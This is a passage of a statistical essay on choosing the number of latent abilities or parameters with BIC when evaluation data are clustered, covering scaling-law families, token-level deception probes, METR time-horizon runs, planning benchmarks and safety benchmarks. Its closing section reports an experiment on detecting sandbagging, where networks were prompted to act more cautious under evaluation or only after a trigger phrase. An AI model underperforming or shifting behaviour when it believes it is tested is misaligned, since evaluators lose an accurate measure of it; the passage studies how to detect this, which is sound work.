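For networks, the clusters could be families that share training data and architecture. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) give each family a hidden variable that all its networks share. Their proof that the estimates approach the true values requires the number of families to grow while the number of networks per family stays fixed, so adding networks from the same few families would not be enough.

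### Dependence inflates the likelihood

Correcting n alone can make BIC worse, because dependence affects the likelihood much more than the penalty. In the earlier comparison with 1,024 examples, BIC added a useless sixth latent to a sparse probe in 0.85% of experiments. If a bug stored every example ten times, the fitted weights would stay the same, but every difference in log-likelihood would become ten times as large, while the penalty for the latent would rise only from ln 1,024 = 6.93 to ln 10,240 = 9.23. BIC would then add the useless latent in about 34% of experiments. If the researcher set n back to 1,024 but left the copies in the likelihood, the rate would rise to 41%.

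Jones avoids this problem because his likelihood already includes the correlation within clusters. The item response fits treat networks as independent, so a smaller n would correct the penalty but not the gains in log-likelihood. If the 134 networks belonged to 30 equal-sized families, with a correlation of about 0.2 within each family, the effective sample size would be about 80. If we changed only n, BIC would switch from two abilities to three. If we also reduced the gains in log-likelihood by the same proportion, adding the second ability would gain about 10,700 nats, less than the penalty of 11,100, and BIC would choose one ability.

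Reducing every gain by the same factor is crude, since networks from one developer may resemble each other more in some abilities than in others. It would be better to build the families into the model, as Cai and colleagues do. Dependence can also affect the held-out comparison, because an ability that merely distinguishes one developer's networks from the rest can improve the prediction when close relatives of the test network are in the training folds. Leaving out all of one developer's networks at a time would test whether the third and fourth abilities generalise to new families.

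### Probes trained on tokens

The same problem arises when researchers train a probe on every token of a small number of prompts. Suppose 100 prompts, half of them deceptive, have 200 tokens each, and every token gets its prompt's label. The dataset has 20,000 rows but only 100 separately assigned labels.

For a latent unrelated to the label, clustering multiplies the average improvement in −2 ln L by about

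1 + (r − 1) ρ_x ρ_y,

where r is the number of tokens per prompt, ρ_x is the correlation between the latent's values on two tokens of the same prompt, and ρ_y is the corresponding correlation for labels. Here ρ_y = 1. If ρ_x = 0.5, a useless latent improves −2 ln L by about 100 on average. BIC's penalty is ln 20,000 = 9.9, so it would accept the latent about 75% of the time.

If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and decays geometrically with distance, each prompt counts as about 11 tokens under Jones's formula for a series, and BIC would still accept a useless latent about 46% of the time. The problem is milder when labels vary within a prompt, as part-of-speech labels do. With ρ_x = 0.5 and ρ_y = 0.1, the average improvement is about 11 instead of 100.

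The simplest solution is to use one activation vector per prompt, either the last token's, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, or an average over tokens. Then n is the number of prompts, and each prompt enters the likelihood once. If the researcher needs a prediction for every token, she can keep all the tokens and compare probes by cross-validation, with all of a prompt's tokens in the same fold.

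### Repeated runs on METR's tasks

The data behind METR's time horizons are clustered in two ways, with repeated runs grouped by task and similar tasks grouped into families. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses data from 26 networks on 228 software tasks, which belong to 79 families. METR typically runs each network eight times on each task, which would give about 47,000 runs.

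The basic candidate assumes that a network's log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. If all runs were independent, this candidate would predict that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. A network tends to be either able or unable to do a particular task, and human time captures only part of what makes a task hard.

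METR originally fitted a separate slope for each network. If eight repeated runs of a task always agreed, a needless slope would improve −2 ln L by 8 on average instead of 1. With 47,000 runs, BIC's penalty for each slope is 10.8, so BIC would keep about a quarter of the needless slopes. METR's fit avoids this by using the success rate on each task, so eight runs count as one observation. It also gives less weight to tasks from large families. When METR left out one family at a time and predicted its results, a single slope shared by all networks did best.

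Nguyen and Fithian propose two alternatives to the shared-slope candidate. The first replaces the straight line with a smooth curve. The second also lets difficulty vary between families and between tasks of the same length, and uses a beta-binomial distribution to allow for agreement between repeated runs. They compared the candidates by five-fold cross-validation, keeping each family in one fold. Combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting tasks gave 12 measures, and both alternatives had better average scores on all of them.

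Much of the improvement came from networks with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. In the fitted curve, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for networks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The scoring rules can also target the quantity of interest. One penalises failures on tasks shorter than a network's estimated time horizon and successes on longer tasks, so it depends only on the estimated horizons. BIC uses the full log-likelihood, which is also higher when a candidate better describes the agreement between repeated runs. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a candidate can do well on the full log-likelihood while estimating success rates poorly. They use a single ability per network throughout, so we cannot learn from their comparison whether software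 tasks require several abilities.

### Two abilities in planning

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how many abilities a set of tasks requires. They used a benchmark of 1,040 questions from eight kinds of planning task, such as listing the actions possible in a given state or finding a fact that can never become true. Their main comparison used nine networks, each tested in three ways: answering directly, reasoning first, and working with a scratchpad.

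Their preferred form multiplies probabilities. With two abilities, the chance of success is

σ(θ_1 − b_1) × σ(θ_2 − b_2),

so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The published BIC values imply n = 9, the number of networks. The table adds BIC with n = 27, which counts each combination of network and test condition.

| Abilities | AIC | BIC, n = 9 | BIC, n = 27 | Held-out loss per answer |
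|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,245 | 21,460 | 22,656 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 20,978 | 21,408 | 23,801 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 22,824 | 23,468 | 27,057 | 0.321 |
| 4 | 24,773 | 25,632 | 30,418 | 0.319 |

BIC selects two abilities at n = 9 but would select one at n = 10 or above, so it adds little support for two. The large drop in held-out loss from one ability to two is better evidence, though it is a narrower test than the cross-validation on the safety benchmarks. Huang and colleagues held out individual answers at random, so the fit used other answers from the same network and other networks' answers to the same question.

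They also report that two abilities did little better than one when the abilities are added instead of multiplied. But their additive version gives both abilities the same weight on every question, so only their sum affects the predictions. This makes it a one-ability model with redundant parameters, so its poor scores are not evidence against abilities that compensate for each other. A fair test would let the weights differ between questions, as the loadings do in the safety study.

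An experiment provides stronger support for a second ability. The researchers gave a network a verified list of the facts reachable in each problem. The list raised its accuracy on questions about reachable facts from 57% to 70%. On three other kinds of task, the list made no clear difference compared with irrelevant text of the same length. In the fitted model, the second ability rose and the first did not clearly change.

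Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the two difficulties of each question from a network's activations. Questions from the same kind of task have similar difficulties, so they tested each probe on a kind of task left out of its training data. In the largest network tested, the mean squared error was 2.72, compared with 4.00 for a baseline that used only the kind of task. However, they chose the best layer using the same held-out tasks, which gives the probes an advantage over baselines with no layer to choose.

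### What the number of abilities is used for

The number of abilities affects which benchmark scores an evaluator can sensibly average. In the safety study, networks that scored well on HarmBench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so averaging the two scores cancels much of the information in both. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging all eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between a random 25-question test and the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82. This correction does not require a second ability, because a single ability can load positively on one benchmark and negatively on another.

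A second use is to shorten the tests. The researchers built a 25-question test for each of their three abilities and compared it with random questions on networks left out of the fitting. Choosing the questions reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.047 for refusal strictness and from 0.048 to 0.041 for truthfulness. The improvement was smallest for contextual harm, from 0.067 to 0.065, and this third ability is also the one on which the selection criteria disagree.

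Item response models can also help detect sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. In this experiment, a system prompt told networks they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so they appeared safer than they normally were. The researchers measured how improbable each network's pattern of answers was, given its estimated ability on HarmBench. They set the threshold so that the test would flag 10% of ordinary networks. It flagged 90% of runs in which the network changed its behaviour only in its weakest category, and 97% of runs in which the network changed its behaviour only after a trigger phrase.

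The first test detected only 35% of the runs in which the network was more cautious on every question, because a uniformly cautious network resembles an ordinary network with higher ability. Comparing the estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same network detected 84% of these runs. With both tests, the researchers detected at least 94% of each kind of run.

The first test assumes a single ability, which could cause false alarms if there are more. A network that is genuinely strong in one ability and weak in another also gives a pattern of answers that is improbable under a one-ability model. The threshold fixes the overall rate of false alarms, but they may fall mainly on networks with unusual ability profiles. To choose between one and two abilities for this test, an evaluator could check which ordinary networks each version flags.
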